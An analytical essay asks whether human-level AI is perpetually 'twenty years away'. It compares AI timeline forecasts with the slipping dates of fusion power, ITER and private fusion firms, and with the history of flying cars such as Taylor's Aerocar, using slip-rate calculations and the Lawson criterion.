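# Is AI "always twenty years away"? Fusion power, flying cars and other late technologies as a guide to AI

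## What does it mean to say that AI is always twenty years away?

An old joke says that fusion power, electricity made by merging light atomic nuclei, is 30 years away and always will be. Each year, the expected date of a practical power plant moves a year later. Skeptics of artificial intelligence (AI) say the same about human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. They also say it about the "intelligence explosion" that some researchers expect, a rapid rise in AI capability in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Skeptics often compare AI to flying cars as well.

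Barry Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the joke in print to 1990, when BusinessWeek quoted Robert L. Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Park said "people have been saying" it, so it must be older, and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. In 1991, U.S. News and World Report printed a variant, that fusion is the energy source of the future and always will be. The wording follows an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. By 2010, Steve Cowley, the head of the UK's Atomic Energy Authority, was repeating the fusion joke on American public radio. Different versions put fusion twenty, thirty or forty years away.

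### From fusion to AI

Human-level AI has "been 20 years in the future since the 1950s", according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), which said the same of fusion power and human exploration of Mars. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) called the fusion joke harsh but fair and applied it to AGI. Tim Chambers's *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away* (June 2026) predicted that AGI, like fusion, would stay that far off. The economist John Quiggin subtitled *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

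The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader version of the comparison in June 2008, well before the current AI boom. For a special report, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked scientists and technologists whether they expected the singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human machines would transform human life. Science Fiction Biology's *The Singularity* (2008) lists ten respondents, of whom only three thought it would come within 70 years. Pinker was among the doubters. He pointed to the domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered automobiles that he had been promised as a child, none of which had arrived.

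A few months later, Pinker (2009) gave a second list of failed predictions in *What Will Change Everything?*, his reply to the annual question that the website Edge puts to a group of thinkers. The list repeated domed cities and nuclear-powered cars and added meat grown in dishes, the internet refrigerator and the paperless office. He also cited the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which depicted suspended animation, missions to Jupiter and humanlike mainframe computers in 2001. *Leading thinkers predict technologies that will turn the world upside-down* (Edge, 2008), a press report on the same question, began its own list of failed predictions with flying cars and personal jetpacks.

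Such lists are persuasive, but they can't show how often predicted technologies fail, because Pinker picked the items for having failed. They also go out of date. For example, meat grown in dishes went on sale in Singapore in 2020.

### The argument inside the joke

Written out in full, the remark becomes an argument:

1. Forecasters gave dates for fusion power, flying cars and similar technologies, and kept replacing those dates with later ones.
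2. Forecasts of human-level AI resemble those forecasts in the ways that affect accuracy.
3. When forecasts of some kind have kept failing, new forecasts of that kind deserve little belief.
4. So present forecasts of human-level AI deserve little belief.

Anyone who reasons this way is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. The past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to use are called the reference class. The skeptic's reference class is fusion, flying cars and jetpacks. Someone who instead estimates a date from chip supply, training methods and test scores is taking the inside view.

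Premise 1 is a matter of record. Premise 3 is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but a late technology always arrives after a run of failed forecasts, so the rule is most misleading just before the arrival. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, because AI forecasts might have been wrong for the same reasons as fusion forecasts, or might resemble them only in having been wrong.

In a passage quoted in knoxa's *Existential risk from AI*, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's timetable for the singularity required brain science to speed up massively. Original discovery does not speed up like that, they wrote, giving neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as examples. If they are right, AI and fusion are late for the same reason. But the argument assumes that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it, and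 a skeptic would have to defend that assumption separately.

A better-understood technology doesn't necessarily arrive first. Physicists have known the laws that govern fusion for decades and have reactor designs that most of them expect to work, yet they have not produced a power plant. This weakens the further argument that the comparison is too generous to AI, and that AI should arrive after fusion because its researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence.

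In *Singular Simplicity*, part of the same IEEE Spectrum report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) dismissed the singularity as "simple-minded" extrapolation. Users of brain-computer links could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed to a specific obstacle, the intense concentration each bit demands of the user. The fusion argument also extrapolates, from missed dates instead of rising curves, so it too needs a specific account of what would keep the dates slipping.

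### Never, late, or nobody knows

"Little belief" can mean several things, and skeptics who share the joke do not share a conclusion.

The boldest reading is that human-level AI will never come. Missed dates show only that it has not come yet. Concluding that it never will requires a separate argument that it is impossible or that people will stop trying. Few prominent skeptics claim this. Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity might one day occur. Gary Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, lists among his core beliefs that AGI is achievable, though not through large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

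A more modest reading is that human-level AI will come late, well after the dates now on offer. This is itself a forecast, and it needs a number. The slip rate supplies one: the years by which the forecast arrival date moves later per calendar year. If a forecast made in year F₁ gives arrival in year A₁, and a later forecast made in year F₂ gives A₂, then

slip rate = (A₂ − A₁) / (F₂ − F₁).

Take an invented technology and three forecasts made ten years apart.

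| Forecast made in | Forecast arrival | Years away | Slip rate since previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2010 | 20 | – |
| 2000 | 2020 | 20 | 1 |
| 2010 | 2025 | 15 | 0.5 |

Between 1990 and 2000 the predicted date slipped by ten years, a slip rate of 1, so the technology stayed exactly twenty years away, as in the joke about fusion. Between 2000 and 2010 the date slipped by only five years, a rate of 0.5. The technology was still behind schedule, but it was getting closer. A slip rate of 0 would mean that it was on schedule, and a negative rate would mean that forecasters were bringing the date forward. If forecasters in 2020 had predicted 2023, the rate for that decade would have been −0.2.

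If the slip rate s stays constant below 1, the technology eventually arrives. The forecast wait shrinks by 1 − s years each year, so a technology forecast to be W years away arrives after W / (1 − s) years. In the example, someone in 2010 who expected the slip rate to stay at 0.5 would have doubled the forecast wait of 15 years to 30 and predicted 2040. At 0.75, the average over the whole twenty years, the wait becomes 60 years. At 1 it never ends. Popik records a newsgroup joker who said in 2006 that fusion had been 40 years away three decades earlier and was now 25 years away. Those dates, 2016 and 2031, give a slip rate of 0.5, so fusion would still arrive eventually if that rate held.

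The calculation is meaningful only if the forecasts concern the same thing and come from comparable people. Jokes are not data, but the ones about AI suggest that the expected date has moved earlier. A person who put human-level AI 20 years away in 2019 expected it in 2039, while one who puts it 5 to 10 years away in 2026 expects it between 2031 and 2036. Chambers supports his "perpetually" with a passage from IEEE Spectrum reporting that timelines have shortened, which is the opposite of what the fusion comparison requires.

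The remaining reading is that today's forecasters have no special knowledge, so their dates carry no information. Pinker took this position in 2009, writing that he had "little faith in anyone's ability to predict" what would change everything. He noted errors in both directions, since the makers of *2001* foresaw humanlike computers that did not arrive and failed to foresee laptops and word processing. Such doubt widens the range of possible dates at both ends, so it gives no more support to "twenty years" than to "two".

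Skeptics sometimes draw confident conclusions from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless". They argue that nobody knows how to build it, or somebody would have done so already. They point to possible bottlenecks in model design, hardware, data and training environments, and perhaps in cognitive science. These are good reasons to be uncertain about the date, but they don't justify the researchers' conclusion that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be vanishingly small.

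In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026) replied to a video in which Hattiangadi makes the same case. He objected that nothing in the reasoning is specific to AI, so it would dismiss every technology that does not exist yet. His example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of drawing power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One case does not show how often such dismissals are wrong, but it does show that a technology can be close even when nobody can say how it would work.

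### Three things that might be late

"AI" in the joke can mean useful AI, human-level AI or an intelligence explosion, and a skeptic can be right about one and wrong about another.

Useful AI means systems that do work people value, whatever else they cannot do. Such systems already exist, as even skeptics acknowledge. Quiggin used AI, "in its role as improved Google", to find the 2005 review that his post reprints. Hattiangadi and colleagues accept that AI systems write and debug code, and Marcus grants that language models have their uses. None of them thinks that this settles anything about human-level AI, and their logic is right, because a machine can be valuable at many tasks and still lack abilities that other work requires.

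Human-level AI is harder to date because people disagree about what would count. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had offered a definition involving a company worth $1 billion. According to Fortune, few researchers accept that definition, and they do not agree on a better one. Dwayne Monroe (2026) reports with some disgust in *The AGI Inquisition* that by early September Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman were proclaiming the age of AGI after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later Quiggin put superhuman AI twenty years off. "Superhuman" is a higher bar than "human-level", so part of that gap may come from the difference in terms. A slip rate for AGI can likewise change because forecasters revised either the date or the definition.

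The intelligence explosion depends on further steps, which its advocates do not all put in the same order. In the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Glenn Zorpette described a sequence in which engineers first build a computer of greater-than-human intelligence, and machines then design smarter machines in weeks or days. In the 2026 forecast that Hattiangadi and colleagues criticize, Alan Chan and coauthors instead expect full automation of AI research by 2028, then an explosion, then superhuman AI. On this account, competence at one occupation triggers the explosion, which could therefore begin while AI still could not do much of what people do. Showing that full human-level AI was far off would not rule it out.

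The reverse also holds. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz (geohot, 2026), who runs a driver-assistance hardware company, expects machines or some hybrid to succeed humanity in the long run but denies that there will be a sudden takeoff. He points to physical delays. A chip takes three months to make, parts arrive wrong or fail, and faster thinking does not speed up a cargo ship. Those delays would slow a takeoff that needed new hardware, but they are not a reason to doubt human-level AI. They would do less to slow a takeoff that relied on better software for existing chips.

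Economic transformation is a further step, and Quiggin explained why in his old review. In the fuller text, which he posted as John Q in *Singularity review repost* (2012), he assumed that computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain in twenty years. The effect on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If it is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth elsewhere carries on as before. If it is above 1, the share rises and a growing part of the economy advances at the pace of the computer industry. Annual progress in digital communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent to about 70 percent around 1990. Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he was much more open to the idea than the subtitle he gave the review in 2026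 suggests. He would not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it worth planning for.

Dan Williams (2026) draws a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He splits the case for imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improving AI, vastly superhuman systems and the transformation of society, and notes that each combines a direction with a speed. Fusion's record is relevant to speed but is little guide to direction, since a technology can be decades late and still be on its way.

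Forecasts for the different targets need not move together. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes AI as getting a bit more useful every month for years, without a sudden jump or a stall. Over part of that period, experts went from doubting short AGI timelines in 2025 to suddenly predicting, in early 2026, that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

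## How late is fusion power, and why?

Judged by its early forecasts, fusion power is nearly thirty years late. In February 1968 David J. Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in the magazine Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years. He thought reaching the power grid might take another 20 to 30 years, which puts the first plants between 1993 and 2003. Half a century later, Temming revisited the prediction in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* and reported that optimists expected fusion on the grid no sooner than 2040. The expected date had therefore moved from 1998, the middle of Rose's range, to 2040. That is 42 years of slippage in 50, a slip rate of 0.84 years per year, not far below the joke's rate of 1.

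### Forty years of forecasts

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) gathered 45 statements, published between 1986 and 2022, about how many years away fusion was. Some concerned a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, and others a commercial plant. They fitted a straight line to each group and found that the predicted wait shrank by 0.25 years per calendar year for a demonstration plant and 0.43 for a commercial plant. The predicted dates therefore slipped by about 0.75 and 0.57 years per calendar year, respectively.

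These rates are shaky, and neither trend is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so if the forecasts had no trend, chance would produce slopes at least this steep about one time in five or six. Each line accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in its group. If the lines are extended, the wait for a commercial plant reaches zero around 2100, several years before the wait for a demonstration plant does, which makes no sense because a demonstration plant should come first. The researchers also swap the two slopes in one sentence, though their table and the next sentence have them right.

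About a dozen of the 45 statements repeat some version of the joke that "fusion is always X years away". Takeda and colleagues counted these, reasoning that a scientist who quotes 50 years when 30 was also available probably has something like 50 in mind. They may be right, but X was 50 in the versions they found from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on, so part of the measured progress toward commercial fusion is a change in the joke's wording. Sincere forecasts could also keep the same number of years as time passed. A book by Garry McCracken and Peter Stott predicted in 2005 that a fusion power plant would be on the grid "within 30 years", and the 2012 edition kept the phrase.

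A curve fits the statements better than a straight line, and the curved trends are significant. Takeda and colleagues give four values, ten years apart, from the curve for demonstration plants. The arrival dates and slip rates are calculated from these values.

| Forecasts made around | Years away | Implied arrival | Slip rate over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
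| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

In the 1990s the expected date for fusion power receded by almost two years for every year that passed, faster than the one year per year that the joke implies. Over the next decade it receded at about the joke's rate, and after 2012 it stopped moving. I would not rely heavily on the result for the years after 2012, because it depends on the end of a fitted curve, where some of the statements come from startups that want to impress investors.

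Individual projects provide cleaner series of dates, because one organization sets them all. The best-known is ITER, an experimental reactor that China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel away from the walls. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, in 2011 construction delays moved the date of "first plasma" from 2016 to 2019, and a year later they moved it to 2020. In 2016 ITER's council set it at 2025, and in 2024 managers replaced it with a start of operations in 2034. Between 2011 and 2024, the target moved from 2019 to 2034, a slip of about 1.15 years per year.

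That figure exaggerates the slippage, because the milestone changed. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test at less than 1 percent of full current, in a machine that still lacked key parts. The machine due in 2034 is much more complete. The date for full magnetic energy moved only from 2033 to 2036, and the date for running on real fusion fuel from 2035 to 2039. The two schedules were eight years apart, so these dates slipped by about 0.4 and 0.5 years of delay per year.

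Since then construction has run ahead of schedule. ITER (2026) announced in July that workers had installed the sixth of the reactor's nine core modules almost six months early. According to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (罗, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, they installed the seventh on November 25 and 26 and should finish the last two by the second quarter of 2027. Workers must then weld the modules into a closed ring.

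Private companies' dates also slip. Helion Energy, a startup backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced in 2023 that it would supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028. Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) found that the company had removed a prediction of electricity by 2028 from its website. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, a term the site does not define. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives the new date for full power as the end of 2030. The date therefore slipped two years in three, a rate of 0.67, although Helion had always allowed for a ramp-up after 2028, so the two dates do not mark quite the same event.

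Helion had also said that its prototype, Polaris, would show as soon as 2024 that it could produce more electricity than it consumes. It has since changed the goal to demonstrating electricity from fusion, which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Because a company can keep a date by promising less for it, any measure of slip rates has to account for changes in the goal.

### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

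Physicists can measure how close an experiment has come to a working reactor. By that measure, fusion advanced quickly for decades before progress stalled.

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires very high temperatures. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, are the easiest pair to fuse. They produce a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy released, and a neutron, which carries the rest.

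In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out the conditions a useful reactor would have to meet. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set out his reasoning. Lawson first imagined a plasma that loses energy only as radiation, while the helium nuclei produced by fusion stay inside and heat it. Both the heating and the radiation grow with the square of the density, so only temperature determines which is larger. Heating exceeds radiation above 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), about 50 million degrees Celsius.

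A real plasma also leaks heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Let n be the density of nuclei, T the temperature and Q the energy gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. In a steady plasma, heating balances losses:

(0.2 + 1/Q) × P = 3nT/τ + R

Here P is the fusion power in each cubic meter. The helium nuclei supply 0.2P of heat and the operators supply P/Q from outside. On the right, 3nT is the stored heat and R is the radiation. P and R both grow with n², so P = pn² and R = rn², where p and r depend only on temperature. Rearranging gives

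nTτ = 3T² / [(0.2 + 1/Q)p − r].

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. A higher gain, Q, makes the denominator smaller and so requires a larger triple product. At ignition the plasma heats itself, so the operators can switch off the external heating, and 1/Q is zero. These requirements on temperature, density and time are the Lawson criteria.

At temperatures between roughly 10 and 20 keV, the fusion rate at a given density rises at about the square of the temperature. The triple product needed for a given gain therefore changes little with temperature, so physicists can use it as a single measure of progress. In magnetic machines, breakeven (Q = 1) takes a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV-seconds per cubic meter.

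Outside that temperature range, a high triple product can be misleading. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), an update of their earlier survey, Wurzel and Hsu list a 2018 shot at MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, with a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹. But its temperature was only 2.6 keV, far too low for breakeven.

Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, which allows two different kinds of machine. In its record shot, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton held a plasma far thinner than air with a confinement time of 0.28 seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a tiny fuel capsule. Its plasma is more than a hundred billion times denser than TFTR's and lasts less than a tenth of a billionth of a second.

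The company General Fusion used explosives to squeeze a plasma, which should have heated it, but the heat escaped too fast. In the best shot, the density of electrons rose almost two-hundredfold, while the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, because the compression took 139 microseconds and the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

A power plant needs much more than breakeven in the plasma. Suppose half the electricity used by a plant's heaters reaches the fuel as heat, and its turbines turn 40 percent of the heat from the fuel into electricity. Each unit of heating then uses two units of electricity. To replace that electricity and have four times as much left over to sell, the plant must generate ten units, which takes 25 units of heat. The heaters supply one of those and fusion must supply the other 24, so Q must be about 24. With a laser that is only 10 percent efficient,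 the same calculation gives a Q of about 124. Wurzel and Hsu put the likely requirement at 20 or more for magnetic fusion and 100 or more for laser fusion.

### Fast growth, then a long gap

For 25 years, the triple product grew faster than almost any other measure in engineering. Below are the main steps for tokamaks in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, with the doubling times they imply.

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product | Doubling time since previous row |
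|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Alcator C (MIT) | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |
| TFTR (Princeton) | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 years |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 14 years |

From 1969 to 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average, slightly faster than transistor counts on computer chips, which doubled about every two years. Someone who extended the curve in 1984 would have expected a tokamak to match ITER's projected performance by about 1991. Alfred Nordmann mocked believers in the singularity for this kind of extrapolation, and here his suspicion would have been right.

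No tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product since. The gap looks a little worse than it was, because a record triple product does not mean a record gain. TFTR set its record at 43 keV, well above the most efficient temperature, and that shot had a Q of only 0.16. Two years later, in 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.6, which is still the record for a tokamak. When JET returned to deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023, its operators were practicing long pulses for ITER rather than trying for a higher gain. They set records for total energy from a single shot, with 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ).

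Laser fusion kept improving over the same years. On December 5, 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 MJ of light to a target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to achieve a gain above 1.

The facility as a whole was far from breakeven. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) estimates that the lasers consumed about 422 MJ of electricity, while a commonly quoted lower figure is 300 MJ. On either figure, the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity consumed. Turbines would have turned the 3.15 MJ of fusion energy into perhaps 1.3 MJ of electricity, so the output would have needed to be more than 200 times greater to match what the lasers consumed.

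NIF's lasers are a poor guide to what a power plant would use. The US government built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, and its lasers turn less than 1 percent of their electricity into light on the target. Newer designs might reach 10 percent or more, though nobody has built one at NIF's scale.

The yield has also kept rising. In April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 MJ from 2.1 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13 and the highest in Wurzel and Hsu's update. That yield was about 600 times NIF's best in September 2013, which was 14 kJ. By April 2025 eight of NIF's shots had passed breakeven, but a commercial laser plant would need about eight such shots every second.

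### Was it the money?

Many fusion researchers blame the gap on a lack of money. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan argues that for much of its history fusion had too little funding to solve all of its problems. He directs Columbia University's fusion research center, so he has a stake in this argument, but the history supports him. Funding surged during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Oil prices then fell, budgets collapsed in the late 1980s, and the American program stagnated for about twenty years.

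The best evidence for this view is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) drew up near the start of the surge. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of funding, called Logics, and estimates when each would produce a demonstration reactor. Under Logic V, the maximum useful effort, the reactor could run around 1990. The target was 1998 under Logic III, the reference case, and the early 21st century under the slower Logic II. Under Logic I, the lowest level, "a practical fusion power system might never be built". ERDA's planners put the total cost from 1978 at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

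Congress never sustained even Logic II, the lowest funding level for which the planners gave a date. By the 1990s it was cutting fusion funding deeply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, it appropriated 40 percent less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested and told the department to emphasize plasma science. The United States had built TFTR, the first of the four large tokamaks in the Logic III plan, but closed it in 1997 and never built the other three.

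The planners predicted fusion power in 1998 on the condition that Congress paid for Logic III, and they said that funding was a decision for others. Congress did not pay for it, so people who use fusion as an example of failed forecasting should not count 1998 as a missed date.

Nor is it a success, because nobody found out whether the money would have been enough. In 1979, while budgets were still high, the US government's audit office warned Congress not to count on fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO (1979)). The summary in GAO's *Fusion* said it was premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems they would meet, and called the known ones "formidable". The slowdown after 1984 is also a reason to doubt that money would have been enough. The big machines that governments had approved in the 1970s were running by then, yet the triple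 product took four years to double, when it had once taken little more than one.

A shortage of money is an even weaker explanation for ITER's delays. Its members kept paying as the estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to around €15 billion in 2010, but the schedule still slipped, and the 2024 delay adds another €5 billion. ITER blamed the pandemic, quality failures, parts that proved harder to make than expected and overoptimistic planning. Inspectors found cracks in cooling pipes, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly. More money might have shortened some of these delays, but most look like ordinary problems in building a very large machine for the first time.

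I think the lack of money explains much of the gap after the mid-1990s, because it kept anyone from building a better tokamak. It doesn't show that the dates in the 1976 plan were realistic.

### Big machines and slow lessons

Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so the usual way to improve a tokamak has been to build a bigger one. ITER will have nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. Each of its nine core modules weighs about 1,100 tonnes, and workers had about 5 centimeters to spare on either side when they lowered the seventh between its neighbors.

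A project on this scale also needs governments to agree. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev launched the collaboration at a summit in 1985, and engineers finished a first full design in 1997. The United States withdrew over the price in 1998 and came back in 2003. The partners then spent 18 months arguing about where to put the reactor. Construction of the buildings started in 2010 and assembly of the machine in 2020. If the present schedule holds, ITER will first burn deuterium and tritium in 2039, 54 years after the summit.

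A delay to one machine also delays the next, because engineers learn from each machine how to build its successor. Physicists have to wait for ITER to learn how a self-heating plasma behaves in a large tokamak, and so does anyone whose power plant design depends on the answer. When each experiment takes decades, working through even a few surprises can take a century.

One way around this problem is to use stronger magnets, which can hold a hot plasma in a smaller machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC with magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. It successfully tested the first large magnet in 2021, raised $1.8 billion as a result, and in August 2026 expected to start the machine within months, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's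 own blog. SPARC is also late, and Wurzel and Hsu moved its date back to 2027 when they updated their survey. But a delay of a few years on a machine that takes less than a decade to build is a much smaller problem than ITER's.

### The parts that gain does not measure

A reactor with an excellent triple product could still be useless as a power plant. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as equally important requirements. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with much lower triple products than tokamaks, hoping these designs will be cheaper or easier to sell.

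Neutrons cause much of the engineering trouble. They have no electric charge, so magnets cannot hold them, and they carry four-fifths of the reaction's energy into the wall. A plant would collect most of its heat this way, but the neutrons also damage the wall and make it radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a failure inside the chamber could shut down a plant for months of repairs, TechSpot reports. Engineers have not even settled on a material for the wall. In 2024 ITER switched from beryllium to tungsten, which it considers more suitable for future power plants.

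The supply of tritium fuel is another problem. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and almost none exists in nature. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of it a year, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will always be lost, so the lithium layer must also contain a material that multiplies them. So far researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory.

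These problems predate the gap in the triple product. The 1976 planners knew that reactors would depend on lithium and wanted a separate reactor for engineering research, but the United States never built one. Engineers can't fully test a wall or a breeding system without a strong source of fusion neutrons, and the best source would be a working fusion reactor. More money would have helped, but the work would still have had to wait for advances in the physics.

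Finally, a working plant might not make money. The fuel costs almost nothing, but the machine is expensive and has to run steadily to earn back its cost. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. No grid operator would buy power delivered that way. In *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), a Financial Times extract published by nuclear-news, he rules out a grid connection in the next five to ten years.

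Steven Cowley, who repeated the fusion joke on American radio in 2010 and now runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is more hopeful. He is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. Early plants would then need about ten years of testing, so he expects a commercial reactor around mid-century. A date of 2050 gives a slip rate of 0.9 when compared with Rose's forecast of 1968.

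Economics helps to explain fusion's budgets. When oil was cheap, governments had little reason to hurry, and the 1976 planners had listed the perceived need for fusion first among the factors that would set the program's pace. But economics can't explain why no experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumes, because a demonstration does not have to make a profit.

### Does the new money test the excuse?

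If money was the main obstacle, fusion should be speeding up now. Fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than the record $3.3 billion they raised in all of 2025. There are over 50 private fusion companies, twice as many as five years ago.

This is still less than the $15 billion the 1976 planners asked for, which would be roughly $75 billion at today's prices. A chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces shows total private funding of about $7 billion by 2024, and the past two years bring it to around $14 billion, less than a fifth of the plan. The companies have also spread the money over many competing designs, whereas the planners meant to narrow theirs down to one. Most of it arrived only in the past few years, so a defender of the funding explanation can fairly say that the explanation has only begun to be tested.

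The defender can't make this argument forever, and Helion is an early case that doesn't fit it well. The company has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, but its dates have still slipped. Some critics doubt its physics rather than its budget. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026. In one, Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculates that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. In the other, Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, disputes Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the nuclei cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

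But Helion's unusual design and its dates make it a poor test of fusion in general. A startup that promises power in 2028 can raise money more easily than one that promises it in 2045, so some of these forecasts probably weren't anyone's best guess.

SPARC will be a better test, because it is the best-understood kind of fusion machine and has had enough money to be built. The company says it designed SPARC for a gain above 10, well above the 1 needed to break even. If SPARC passes breakeven soon after it starts, people who blame budgets will have a much stronger case that the long gap in tokamak records came mainly from a shortage of new machines. If it falls well short, they will need another explanation. Even complete success would leave the fuel problem unsolved, since SPARC will not breed its own tritium.

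## Why did flying cars not arrive when working ones were built?

Fusion power is late because nobody has built a working plant, but inventors did build working flying cars. One model was legal both on the road and in the air. On December 8, 1949, Moulton Taylor, an engineer from Longview, Washington, drove a two-seat car to an airport, attached its wings and took off in front of his investors. He spent decades looking for a company to mass-produce it and never found one.

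### The Aerocar

Taylor's Aerocar could tow its own wings, tail and propeller as a trailer. Before a flight the driver flipped up the license plate, connected a driveshaft behind it, swung the wings out and pinned them in place. This took less than 15 minutes, according to the Museum of Flight in Seattle, which owns the last model. The engine would not start unless every connection was right.

In December 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which then regulated American flying, certified the Aerocar as airworthy. By then Taylor had spent nearly eight years, about $750,000 and some 700 hours of flying on it, according to *The Aerocar, a combination car and plane, makes its first public flight* (Cipalla, 2019).

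An Aerocar cost about $12,000 when the cheapest light plane cost about $5,000. Sports Car Market gives a lower list price of $9,995 for a 1954 example, still about twice the price of the plane. Most sources say Taylor built six or seven, though Cipalla allows for as few as five, depending on which prototypes count. The actor Bob Cummings owned one, and a radio station in Portland, Oregon, used another for traffic reports.

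### Forecasts of a plane for every family

Far more people expected to fly their own planes than ever did. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (around 1981) collects the forecasts. In a 1945 study, the Saturday Evening Post predicted that Americans would own between 3 and 15 million personal planes after the war. The Civil Aeronautics Administration predicted between 400,000 and 2 million within ten years. In one survey, 43.5 percent of business and professional people expected to own a plane.

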